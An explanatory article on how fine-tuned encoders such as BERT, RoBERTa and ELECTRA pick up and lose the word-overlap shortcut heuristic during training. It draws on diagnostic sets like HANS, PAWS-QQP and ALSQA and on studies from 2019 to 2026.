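# How fine-tuned language encoders take up and give up shortcut heuristics during training

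## Fine-tuned encoders and the tests that expose shortcut heuristics

An encoder is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Developers first train an encoder on large amounts of ordinary text (pre-training), then train it further on labeled examples of one task, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (fine-tuning). If most question pairs that share their words do mean the same thing, a fine-tuned encoder can get most answers right just by checking for shared words. Such a rule is a shortcut heuristic. It relies on a surface cue and works on most training examples, but it does not hold for the task in general.

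Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups tracked how encoders' use of these rules changes during fine-tuning. They agree that encoders pick up shortcuts early, but disagree about whether further training removes them, whether larger models use them less, and why. Most of the work concerns one shortcut, word overlap, and three encoder families (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA).

### How fine-tuning works

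*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that the later models follow. BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers represent each word using other words in the text. It is an encoder, so it uses the words on both sides, whereas GPT-style text generators use only the words to the left. An encoder also labels a text in one pass, without generating any, so it needs little compute for sorting, filtering and searching.

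BERT joins a pair of sentences into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between them. Each layer then recomputes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). The base-sized model has 12 layers, and each vector holds 768 numbers. The last layer's vector for the front marker serves as a summary of the whole pair.

Fine-tuning adds a classifier head on top of that summary. The head is a matrix W with one row per label. Multiplying it by the summary vector c gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

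p = softmax(Wc), loss = −log p(correct label)

With three labels, the classification head of a base-sized BERT has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. These start at random values, while the 110 million weights below them start at their pre-trained values. Fine-tuning adjusts all these weights together.

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. At each step the model labels a small batch of examples, often 32, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. With batches of 32, an epoch on 392,702 examples takes about 12,270 steps. Researchers differ on how many epochs count as "long" training. Devlin and colleagues recommended two to four. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one epoch and after six. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious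 Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) trained models for 20. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

The size of each weight update depends on the learning rate, which changes during training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, increased it linearly over the first 6 percent of steps and then decreased it linearly to zero. Bandel and colleagues used the same schedule for BERT and RoBERTa. On this schedule, a model one epoch into a six-epoch run is not interchangeable with a model at the end of a one-epoch run, even though both have seen the same number of examples. The first model's learning rate is still about 89 percent of its peak, so its weights are still changing quickly, while the second model's learning rate has already fallen to zero.

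A run is one fine-tuning with its own random seed, which sets the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times and varied only those two things, which is unusual. Tu and colleagues report the mean of five runs. Bandel and colleagues report the median of six, and their BERT and RoBERTa runs also differ in learning rate. A median of six is a reasonable summary only if the runs resemble one another.

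### BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

The three families share most of their architecture and differ mainly in pre-training. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on two tasks. In the first, the training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a blank, and the model predicts the originals. In the second, the model sees two passages and predicts whether one followed the other in the source. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The base model has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) and the large one has 340 million.

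RoBERTa is BERT with an improved training procedure. Liu and colleagues kept the task of predicting missing words, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. They trained for 500,000 steps with batches of about 8,000 sequences, while BERT trained for a million steps with batches of 256, so RoBERTa processed roughly sixteen times as many sequences. Its large version has 355 million parameters. When a RoBERTa model outperforms a BERT model of similar size, the extra text, the extra training, or both could explain the difference.

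*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) changed BERT's pre-training task. A small second network, the generator, fills the blanks with plausible words, and the main model decides whether each token is the original or a substitute. Given "the doctor visited the lawyer," the generator might replace "visited" with "called." The main model learns from every token, while BERT learns only from the 15 percent selected for prediction. After pre-training, the generator is discarded and only the main model is fine-tuned. ELECTRA comes in a small version with 14 million parameters, a base version with 110 million, and a large version. For their main experiments, Clark and colleagues trained the small and base models on BERT's data and the large model on 33 billion tokens, ten times as much, so the large and base models differ in training data as well as size.

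Bandel and colleagues also included miniature BERTs of 4, 11 and 41 million parameters, so the models in their experiments range from 4 million to 355 million parameters. They did most of this work about two years before publishing it, and they noted in 2022 that, by the standards of that time, their models could be larger and their training times longer.

### The three tasks and their training sets

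In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral." The usual training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman built from ten kinds of written and spoken English (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). They showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that was possibly correct and one that was definitely incorrect, so the three labels are about equally common. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him" (quoted by McCoy and colleagues), and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me."

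The MNLI training set has 392,702 pairs, drawn from five of the ten kinds of text. Researchers usually test a model on 9,815 held-out pairs from the same five kinds. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data is called in-domain accuracy.

The second task is paraphrase detection. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Its training set has about 364,000 pairs. Tu and colleagues give the typical example of "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", which are paraphrases.

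The third task is reading comprehension, where a model reads a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a harder version in which 43,498 of the 130,319 training questions have no answer in the passage. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable, with a plausible wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. A model for this task scores each token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and abstains if no stretch of text scores well enough. Bandel and colleagues also trained models on a simpler version, which only requires predicting whether the question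 has an answer.

### The lexical overlap heuristic and the sets that break it

The lexical overlap heuristic is the rule that two texts that share most of their words match in meaning. A model that follows it labels such texts "entailment" in natural language inference, "paraphrase" in paraphrase detection, and "answerable" in reading comprehension.

The heuristic is usually right on the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched MNLI for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89 percent of the time where it applies. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy over the training set. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report that QQP has about 1,000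 pairs with exactly the same words in a different order, and that only a fifth of those are not paraphrases.

Such counts depend on how overlap is measured. Bandel and colleagues divide the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" overlap completely by that measure, because all three words of the shorter sentence appear in the longer one. The pair does not qualify under the stricter test of McCoy and colleagues, because "have" and "never" are missing from the premise.

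Ordinary held-out examples contain too few exceptions to show whether a model relies on overlap. Researchers therefore build diagnostic sets that include both examples where a given heuristic gives the right answer (heuristic-consistent) and examples where it gives the wrong one (heuristic-inconsistent). For natural language inference, the standard diagnostic set is HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, which targets word overlap and two narrower heuristics. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of words within it. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

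| Heuristic (and set) | Pair on which the heuristic is right | Pair on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (HANS) | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence (HANS) | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
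| Constituent (HANS) | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |
| Lexical overlap (PAWS-QQP) | What should I prefer study or job? / What should I prefer job or study? | Can a bad person become good? / Can a good person become bad? |

HANS has 10,000 examples for each heuristic, half consistent with the heuristic and half inconsistent. McCoy and colleagues used a program to generate them all from templates, with nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. For example, doctors can visit lawyers and lawyers can visit doctors, so a model cannot find the answer by comparing how likely the two sentences are. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" is often unclear for such pairs. If a model trained with MNLI's three labels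 answers "neutral" or "contradiction", its answer counts as non-entailment.

PAWS-QQP is a similar test for paraphrase detection, with sentences closer to real ones. Zhang and colleagues took questions from QQP and used a program to swap words or names of the same kind. A language model filtered out clumsy results, and human annotators repaired or rejected the rest. Five raters then judged each pair, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. The sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS (by Tu and colleagues' count), and their grammar is more complex. A model may therefore fail on PAWS-QQP because it relies on word overlap or because the sentences are too complex for it.

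For reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues built their own dataset, ALSQA. They took SQuAD 2.0 questions that shared few words with the passage and asked annotators to reword them using the passage's vocabulary without changing the meaning. ALSQA has 365 questions, all with high word overlap with the passage, and about half are answerable.

### The heuristic gap

Bandel and colleagues reduce a model's behavior on a diagnostic set to one number, the heuristic gap, which they write HEUR:

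HEUR = accuracy on heuristic-consistent examples − accuracy on heuristic-inconsistent examples

On the overlap part of HANS, a model that always answers "entailment" gets every consistent example right and every inconsistent one wrong, so its gap is 100 − 0 = 100. A model that guesses between entailment and non-entailment with equal probability has an expected gap of 50 − 50 = 0. A model that is always right also has a gap of zero, because 100 − 100 = 0. A gap of zero can therefore mean that a model has mastered the task or that it has learned nothing about these sentences, and both accuracies are needed to distinguish the two cases.

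The gap can also be negative, when a model does better on the inconsistent examples. A model that guessed evenly among MNLI's three labels would answer "entailment" a third of the time, so it would get about 33 percent of the consistent examples and 67 percent of the inconsistent ones right, a gap of about −34. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowdworkers on a sample of HANS. They got 75 percent of the entailment examples and 77 percent of the others right, a gap of −2, so their many mistakes did not lean toward the heuristic.

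PAWS-QQP scores need some care to interpret because the test's two parts differ in size. Only 28 percent of its 677 pairs, about 191, are paraphrases, and these form the consistent part. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would have a gap of 100 on both PAWS-QQP and HANS, but its overall accuracy would be 28 percent on PAWS-QQP and 50 percent on HANS. Because the consistent part is so small, one pair changes the accuracy on it, and therefore the gap, by half a point.

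## How early in fine-tuning shortcuts appear

Ordinary training data makes it hard to tell when a shortcut appears. Sentence pairs with shared words may also be easy for other reasons, so early success on them does not prove that a model is relying on the shared words. In 2020 and 2021, two research groups avoided this problem by building training data with a cue they controlled, and a third measured which words a model's predictions depended on. All three concluded that models learn shortcuts first.

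### A planted cue in MNLI

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a number to the hypothesis in 30 percent of MNLI examples as a cue to the label: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the dataset, in which the number matched the correct label in 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of these examples. In the 90 percent version, about 106,000 training examples had a correct number, about 12,000 had a wrong one, and the other 275,000 had none.

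They also made two test sets in which every hypothesis has a number that is always right in the "biased" set and always wrong in the "anti-biased" set. For instance, the hypothesis "Jobs never held onto an idea for long" contradicts its premise, so it gets a 0 in the biased set and a 1 in the anti-biased set. The sentences are otherwise alike, so any difference in accuracy comes from the number.

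Early in training, BERT-base reached 100 percent on the biased test and fell to almost 0 percent on the anti-biased one, a heuristic gap of nearly 100 points. This took fewer than 10,000 steps in all four versions, which is less than one epoch if the batches held 32 examples. Random guessing among three labels would score 33 percent, so an accuracy near zero means the model was following the number and ignoring the sentences. The split was clearer when the number was more reliable. Utama and colleagues base their argument on the shortcut's arrival and do not discuss whether accuracy on the anti-biased test later recovers.

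The planted number is much easier to learn than word overlap. It appears in 30 percent of the training examples, while complete word overlap occurs in only 0.6 percent, by McCoy and colleagues' count. It is also a single token, whereas overlap is a relation between two sentences. The experiment therefore shows how fast an encoder can adopt a shortcut under favorable conditions.

### Early shortcuts in unaltered data

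Utama and colleagues also found signs of early shortcut use in the original MNLI. They wanted to detect shortcuts that nobody had identified in advance, and reasoned that a barely trained model would get most of its correct answers through shortcuts. A model trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples wasn't confident enough to be useful, because most of its predictions had a probability of about 0.4, only slightly above the 0.33 of a random guess. Training for three epochs on 2,000 examples made the model confident, but its accuracy on other examples was still only 60 to 70 percent.

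To check what such models had learned, the researchers trained ten of them with different seeds and samples. They split the held-out MNLI examples by whether a simple classifier that used only word overlap got them right. The barely trained BERT models scored 79 to 85 percent on the examples the classifier got right and 56 to 59 percent on the rest. Splitting by a classifier that saw only the hypothesis gave a similar difference, 72 to 77 percent against 48 to 50 percent. With batches of 32, three epochs on 2,000 examples take fewer than 200 steps, so almost from the start of fine-tuning, BERT does better on examples that these cues can solve. Those examples may also be easier in other ways, which this comparison cannot rule out, unlike the test with the planted number.

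Utama and colleagues used the detector to weight examples when training a full model. Each example's weight was 1 − p, where p is the probability that the barely trained model assigned to the correct label. An example that the detector labeled correctly with 95 percent confidence therefore had a weight of 0.05. Average accuracy on HANS over five runs rose from 61.5 to 68.6 percent.

A variation on this method showed that a model kept from learning shortcuts early in training can still learn them later. For paraphrase detection, the researchers gradually made the weights more equal. When the weights became fully equal by the end of training, performance on PAWS fell back to that of an ordinary model.

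Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, studied single words instead of overlap. A word such as "never" can be a shortcut in MNLI because crowdworkers often used negation to write contradictions. To rank such words, they used local mutual information (LMI), which combines how common a word is with how strongly it points to a label:

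LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y|w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) measures how often word w occurs with label y, p(y|w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. If two words each occur with "contradiction" 80 percent of the time but one is 100 times as common, the more common word's LMI is 100 times as high. The top 5 percent of words by LMI are mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

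Du and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which words a prediction depended on. The method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the predicted probability responds to each word along the way. In 25.3 percent of MNLI training examples, the highest-scoring word was among the top 5 percent by LMI. That figure is hard to interpret because words like "is" and "not" are so common that a randomly chosen word would often be in that group too. The position of the highest-scoring word is more informative. The task is to compare the hypothesis with the premise, but that word was in the hypothesis for 94.6 percent of contradictions and 96.3 percent of neutral pairs.

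One study compared a model after its first epoch with the final model after six. It took matching labels and similar word scores from the two as a sign that an example relied on a shortcut. It then used this measure and the LMI ranking to divide the training set into a shortcut half and a hard half. When BERT trained on the shortcut half first, its validation accuracy rose, then fell when training moved on to the hard half.

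Du and colleagues froze the encoder during the first epoch so that the random starting weights of the new classifier would not disturb the pre-trained ones, and this weakens the claim about timing. They also computed the word scores through the classifier alone. The "early" model is therefore a trained classifier on top of an unchanged BERT. This result shows that a classifier can easily read these cues from the vectors that pre-training provides, but not that fine-tuning pushes the encoder itself toward shortcuts first. The division into halves is also partly circular, since agreement with the first-epoch model helped define the shortcut examples and they were therefore bound to look quick to learn.

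Unlike these two studies, Bandel and colleagues measured the heuristic gap after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Their results are the basis for the view that longer training reduces shortcut use.

### How much easier shortcuts are to learn

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, compared the difficulty of learning a shortcut with that of learning the skill it replaces. They took reading-comprehension questions from the original SQuAD and made an easy and a hard version of each. For example, one question asks when Luther graduated. The hard passage gives both 1501, when he entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, so the model has to recognize that receiving a degree means graduating. The easy passage leaves out the sentence with 1501, so the model only has to find a year.

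This dataset has 6,306 pairs of training questions. A second dataset, with 7,562 pairs, targets word matching. Its easy passages include a sentence that shares most of the question's words, while its hard passages have only a paraphrase of that sentence. The researchers made the paraphrases by machine-translating the sentences from English to German to Chinese and back to English. They checked a sample of 80 questions by hand and found that 76 were answerable.

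They then fine-tuned BERT-base separately on the easy and hard versions and measured F1, which here reflects how closely the predicted answer's words match the correct answer's. On the first dataset, BERT reached 90 percent F1 on its training questions after about 250 steps with the easy versions and about 350 with the hard ones.

The researchers also masked part of BERT's last layer, so the component that picks the answer received only some of the 768 numbers for each token. After 400 training steps, 96 numbers were enough for an F1 of 91 percent on the easy questions, while the hard questions required 384. Because the layers below stayed intact, this indicates how much of the encoder's output is needed to pick the answer, not how a smaller model would perform.

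Lai and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of easy questions, which can be answered with a shortcut, and hard ones, which require a harder skill. As the share of easy questions rose from 0 to 90 percent, F1 on hard test questions fell from 69 to 55 percent for BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network that predates BERT. BERT scored higher but also declined, while scores on easy test questions changed little. They concluded that a large share of shortcut questions keeps a model from learning the harder skill. But the training set stayed the same size, so a model trained on 90 percent easy questions had only a tenth as many hard ones as a model trained on hard questions alone, which could explain part of the decline.

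The training curves show more directly that models learn the easy questions first. In every mixture tracked, the performance gap between easy and hard questions widened steeply at first, then held steady or narrowed slightly. For BiDAF trained with 10 percent easy questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and later fell to 24. With 90 percent easy questions, F1 on the easy ones then stayed around 85 percent for 800 steps, while performance on the hard ones barely changed.

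This gap is weaker evidence of shortcut use than a gap on HANS. In the Luther example, looking for a year leaves two candidates, whereas the overlap heuristic on HANS gives a definite wrong answer. Even a model that used no shortcut could do worse on the hard questions.

### Why simple, frequent cues come first

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple rules before complex ones. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Lai and colleagues argue that this favors shortcuts, because they are easy to compute and work on many examples. In their account, once the model has learned a shortcut, too few unsolved examples remain for it to learn anything more sophisticated. Du and colleagues agree that shortcuts are learned first but expect later training to shift to the harder examples, where the loss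 can still fall.

A simplified calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose there are two labels, and a cue appears in 100 training examples and is right in 90 of them. With the loss function used in fine-tuning, each example pushes on the model in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every example, so the net push toward using the cue is:

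90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40

As the model comes to rely on the cue, the push weakens. When the model gives 90 percent probability to whichever label the cue indicates, the push is zero:

90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0

At that point, a rule that was right in all 100 examples would still receive a push of 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 18, half of it from the ten counterexamples. With one counterexample in 100 instead of ten, the same calculation gives about 2, so the pressure to learn the real rule persists but can be very weak.

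The calculation also shows that frequency alone cannot explain why shortcuts come first. At the start, a rule that is always right would receive a push of 100 × 0.5 = 50, more than the cue's 40. The cue must also be easier to detect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a simple linear model with two labels. The cue dominates if

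s × (2α − 1) > c

where s is the strength of the cue in the input, c is the strength of the real feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue is right. If the cue is right 90 percent of the time, it has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the real feature. If it is right 60 percent of the time, it has to be more than five times as strong. BERT adopted the planted number in MNLI even at 60 percent. MNLI has three labels, so the exact threshold does not apply, but the result fits a cue that is far easier to detect than the relation between two sentences.

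A cue with no counterexamples is an extreme case, because training never entirely stops pushing the model to rely on it. Du and colleagues came close to this by putting a double quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10 percent of MNLI's entailment examples. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data for six epochs. When they tested it on pairs that all had the mark, it answered "entailment" every time. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was 82.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for a model trained without the planted mark.

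### Tests of the explanation in 2025 and 2026

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a small network trained on artificial data learns the shortcut first. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases.

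At first, the network's sensitivities to the real rule and to the shortcut grow at similar percentage rates, but its sensitivity to the shortcut starts out much larger. The network soon uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently. Those examples then contribute little to the loss, which slows learning of the real rule. If counterexamples to the shortcut are rare enough, the network still gets nearly all of them wrong after as much training as it would have needed to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut.

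For more common counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis, not a full proof. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the real rule if λ was large enough. It also kept the shortcut, in separate neurons. In the simplified analysis, which follows a single neuron, the real rule's influence grows at this rate:

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ)

The rate is about 0.40 when 10 percent of examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1 percent are. At 1 percent, the real rule would take more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut as at 10 percent.

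Two other theories from 2026 have support from experiments on image models. Both sets of experiments use versions of Colored-MNIST, in which a network decides whether a handwritten digit is low or high, and the digit's color is a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network learned color quickly and that the digit itself became dominant only later. They attribute color's early lead to its prominence in the raw data, where it accounts for 25.4 percent of the variation between images, compared with 16.6 percent for the low/high distinction. It is unclear whether this carries over to word overlap, which is a relation between two texts and not a property of either one.

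Li and colleagues explain what happens next by treating training examples as players in an evolutionary game. Each example's strategy is to push the network toward either the shortcut or the real feature, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads. In their model, the shortcut prevails if each step uses the whole training set, while the real feature prevails if each step uses a small random batch. In their experiment, training with batches of 128 produced a network whose gradients distinguished digits better than colors, and training on the full set had the opposite effect.

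Encoder fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so the theory of Li and colleagues suggests that shortcuts should usually fade. This fits poorly with evidence that some runs keep them, although Li and colleagues say that a network may be unable to unlearn a shortcut if it learns too much of it early on. Their theory assumes that the network has separate parts for the two features.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) ties the switch from a shortcut to the real rule to the amount of training data instead of the number of steps. In its theory, a network behaves as if it were seeking the shortest description of the training labels. That description consists of a rule and corrections for the rule's errors, and the corrections get longer as examples are added. A shortcut is shorter than the real rule but needs more corrections. If the real rule takes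 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits of corrections per example, it becomes the better choice above 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on images switched features in the order the theory predicts. A second epoch adds steps but no new examples, so the theory does not predict that a shortcut will fade with more epochs on the same data.

There is less evidence from text. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) added a token that hinted at the label to about 80 percent of a text classifier's training examples. The token's share of the word scores peaked around the third epoch, while accuracy on validation examples without such tokens stayed high. This peak is later than the split that Utama and colleagues found, but the two experiments measure different things, and a model's answers can follow a token before the token's share of the word scores peaks.

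### Where in a network shortcuts sit

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied which layers of image classifiers are responsible for a shortcut. They trained some blocks of layers on ordinary images and others on images with an added cue, such as a watermark that revealed the class, and compared the resulting errors on ordinary images. They found that no single block was responsible. Earlier blocks mostly picked up the cue, and later blocks mostly lost the features that could predict the class without it.

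In a small vision transformer fine-tuned on watermarked images, the second and third of six blocks accounted for about 80 percent of the first effect, and the last block accounted for about 81 percent of the second. The location also depended on the cue. When the shortcut was a link between gender and hair color in photos of faces, the fifth block contributed the most to picking it up. These results describe the order of layers and don't show the order of events in training.

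*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) traced a shortcut in text classifiers to a more specific location. The shortcut was actors' names in movie reviews, and particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words, focused on those names. These heads pushed the model toward a label before it had processed the whole review, and switching them off weakened the shortcut. The two studies used different cues and methods, so the contrast between them may not reflect a general difference between text and images.

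## The view that longer training and larger models reduce shortcut use

An encoder that learns a shortcut early may still give it up. Bandel and colleagues make the strongest case that this usually happens, arguing that encoders abandon the lexical overlap heuristic if fine-tuning goes on long enough and that larger encoders are less prone to adopt it. Other researchers had designed training methods to suppress shortcuts, such as Utama and colleagues' method of weighting training examples. Bandel and colleagues argue that a larger model and a few more epochs bring much of the same benefit, so new methods should have to beat a large, well-trained model.

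They also disagree with Tu and colleagues about how big the effect is. They read that earlier work as showing that larger models and longer fine-tuning helped only marginally, but say their own results show a consistent change that is far from marginal.

### The design

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times, for six epochs each, and tested it after the first and sixth epochs. For each BERT and RoBERTa model, three runs had a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and three had 0.00003, while all the ELECTRA runs used the lower rate. The test set was the overlap part of HANS for models trained on MNLI, PAWS-QQP for those trained on QQP, and ALSQA for those trained on SQuAD 2.0.

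Both measurements come from the same six runs, so a lucky set of seeds at one stage cannot explain the difference between them. But the tables give medians with no measure of spread, and the median run after one epoch may not be the median run after six, so they don't show how many of the runs improved.

### How the researchers built ALSQA

The conference poster *Lexical Generalization Improves with Model Size And Longer Training* describes existing test sets, such as HANS and PAWS, as synthetic and similar to each other. The researchers tried to avoid this weakness with ALSQA, which uses questions worded by people.

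They took the held-out questions of SQuAD 2.0 and measured each question's overlap, the fraction of its content words that also appear in the passage. They compared dictionary forms, so that "shrank" matches "shrink," and ignored names, determiners and question words. They kept only questions with an overlap of 0.4 or less. Annotators then reworded each question until its overlap was above 0.85, using a tool that highlighted the shared words and checked the score. If a question had no answer in the passage, the reworded version had to be unanswerable for the same reason.

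One passage describes the borders of southern California, with Arizona and Nevada to the east and Mexico to the south. The question "What borders with the state of Nevada?" can be answered from the passage (the Mojave Desert), but "What is at the south border with Arizona?" cannot, even though all of its content words appear there.

The researchers trained eight annotators and kept the five who did well on a trial batch. They checked a quarter of each annotator's work and used that annotator's questions only if 95 percent of the checked work passed. Annotators gave up on fewer than 10 percent of the questions. The paper reports 190 answerable and 174 unanswerable questions, which add up to 364, but it gives the total as 365.

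Three factors limit what a gap on ALSQA can show. First, the researchers measured overlap with the sentences around the answer for answerable questions, but with the whole passage for unanswerable ones. The words an unanswerable question shares with the passage may therefore be scattered, and a model that looks for a single matching stretch could reject some of these questions without understanding them. Second, two thirds of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 have answers. A model that favors "answerable" for that reason would show a gap even if it ignored overlap. Third, the results tables cover only the reworded questions. Scores on the original, low-overlap wordings would distinguish a bias toward "answerable" from reliance on overlap.

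The third limit is that ALSQA comes from the same source as the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering test sets differ greatly in how well they reveal shortcut use, partly because some contain the same shortcuts as the training set. ALSQA rewords SQuAD 2.0's questions but keeps their content, so it may keep other cues that crowdworkers left in them.

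### Results on HANS

The largest changes came on HANS. The table gives median accuracy, in percent, after one epoch and after six.

| Model (parameters) | Heuristic-consistent pairs | Heuristic-inconsistent pairs | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4 million) | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 |
| BERT-mini (11 million) | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 |
| BERT-medium (41 million) | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 |
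| BERT-base (110 million) | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
| BERT-large (340 million) | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base (125 million) | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million) | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 |

RoBERTa-base is the clearest example of what Bandel and colleagues describe. After one epoch, it labeled almost every pair "entailment". After six, it got more than three quarters of the inconsistent pairs right, and its accuracy on the consistent pairs had barely fallen. The gap between accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs shrank even more for BERT-base, but partly because its accuracy on the consistent pairs dropped from 97.3 to 62.0 percent. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples rose by at most 1.5 points in the four base and large models.

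Size and training time also seem to be partly interchangeable. RoBERTa-large had a smaller gap after one epoch than RoBERTa-base had after six. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large reached an overall accuracy of 96 percent on this part of HANS. The paper gives its final gap as 4.2, but this may be a misprint, because the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2.

The size trend has an exception among the BERT models. After one epoch, BERT-medium had a gap of 71.2, well below BERT-base's 93.7, although BERT-base is more than twice as large. This may be because smaller models learn everything more slowly, including the shortcut. BERT-medium also got fewer of the consistent pairs right, which fits this explanation.

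The figures for BERT-mini and BERT-medium need some caution. The paper reports that their gaps changed by −42.8 and −54.2, but the gaps in their rows give changes of −62.9 (28.4 − 91.3) and −34.1 (37.1 − 71.2). The reported changes fit if the two models' HANS scores are swapped at one of the two stages. If the six-epoch scores are swapped, the final gaps shrink steadily with model size, from 94.9 for BERT-tiny through 37.1, 28.4 and 18.5 to 14.6 for BERT-large. If the one-epoch scores are swapped, BERT-mini clearly beat BERT-base early on, and BERT-medium was only slightly ahead. In either case, a much smaller model relied on the heuristic less than BERT-base did after one epoch.

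### Weaker results on PAWS and ALSQA

The next table gives the heuristic gaps for the other two tasks, again after one and six epochs. The researchers trained reading-comprehension models either to decide whether a question has an answer or to mark the answer in the passage (span prediction).

| Test | Model | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | RoBERTa | – | 84.4 → 68.2 | 76.0 → 70.9 |
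| PAWS-QQP | ELECTRA | 87.0 → 81.0 | 71.8 → 54.4 | 74.5 → 51.7 |
| ALSQA, answerable or not | ELECTRA | 58.1 → 57.1 | 37.1 → 35.9 | 18.1 → 18.8 |
| ALSQA, span prediction | ELECTRA | 42.0 → 26.0 | 36.6 → 31.2 | 20.4 → 11.7 |
| ALSQA, span prediction | RoBERTa | – | 18.9 → 20.2 | 11.2 → 13.8 |

On PAWS-QQP, every gap shrank with more training, but much less than on HANS. Even the best model, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, labeled 58 percent of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was 56.6 percent, while always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72 percent because most pairs in the test are not paraphrases.

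Larger models did no better than base ones in two of the four comparisons on this test. The gap was 2.7 points wider for ELECTRA-large than for ELECTRA-base after one epoch, and 2.7 points wider for RoBERTa-large than for RoBERTa-base after six. With only about 191 paraphrases in the test, each gap has a standard error of two to three points, so these differences don't show that large models are worse.

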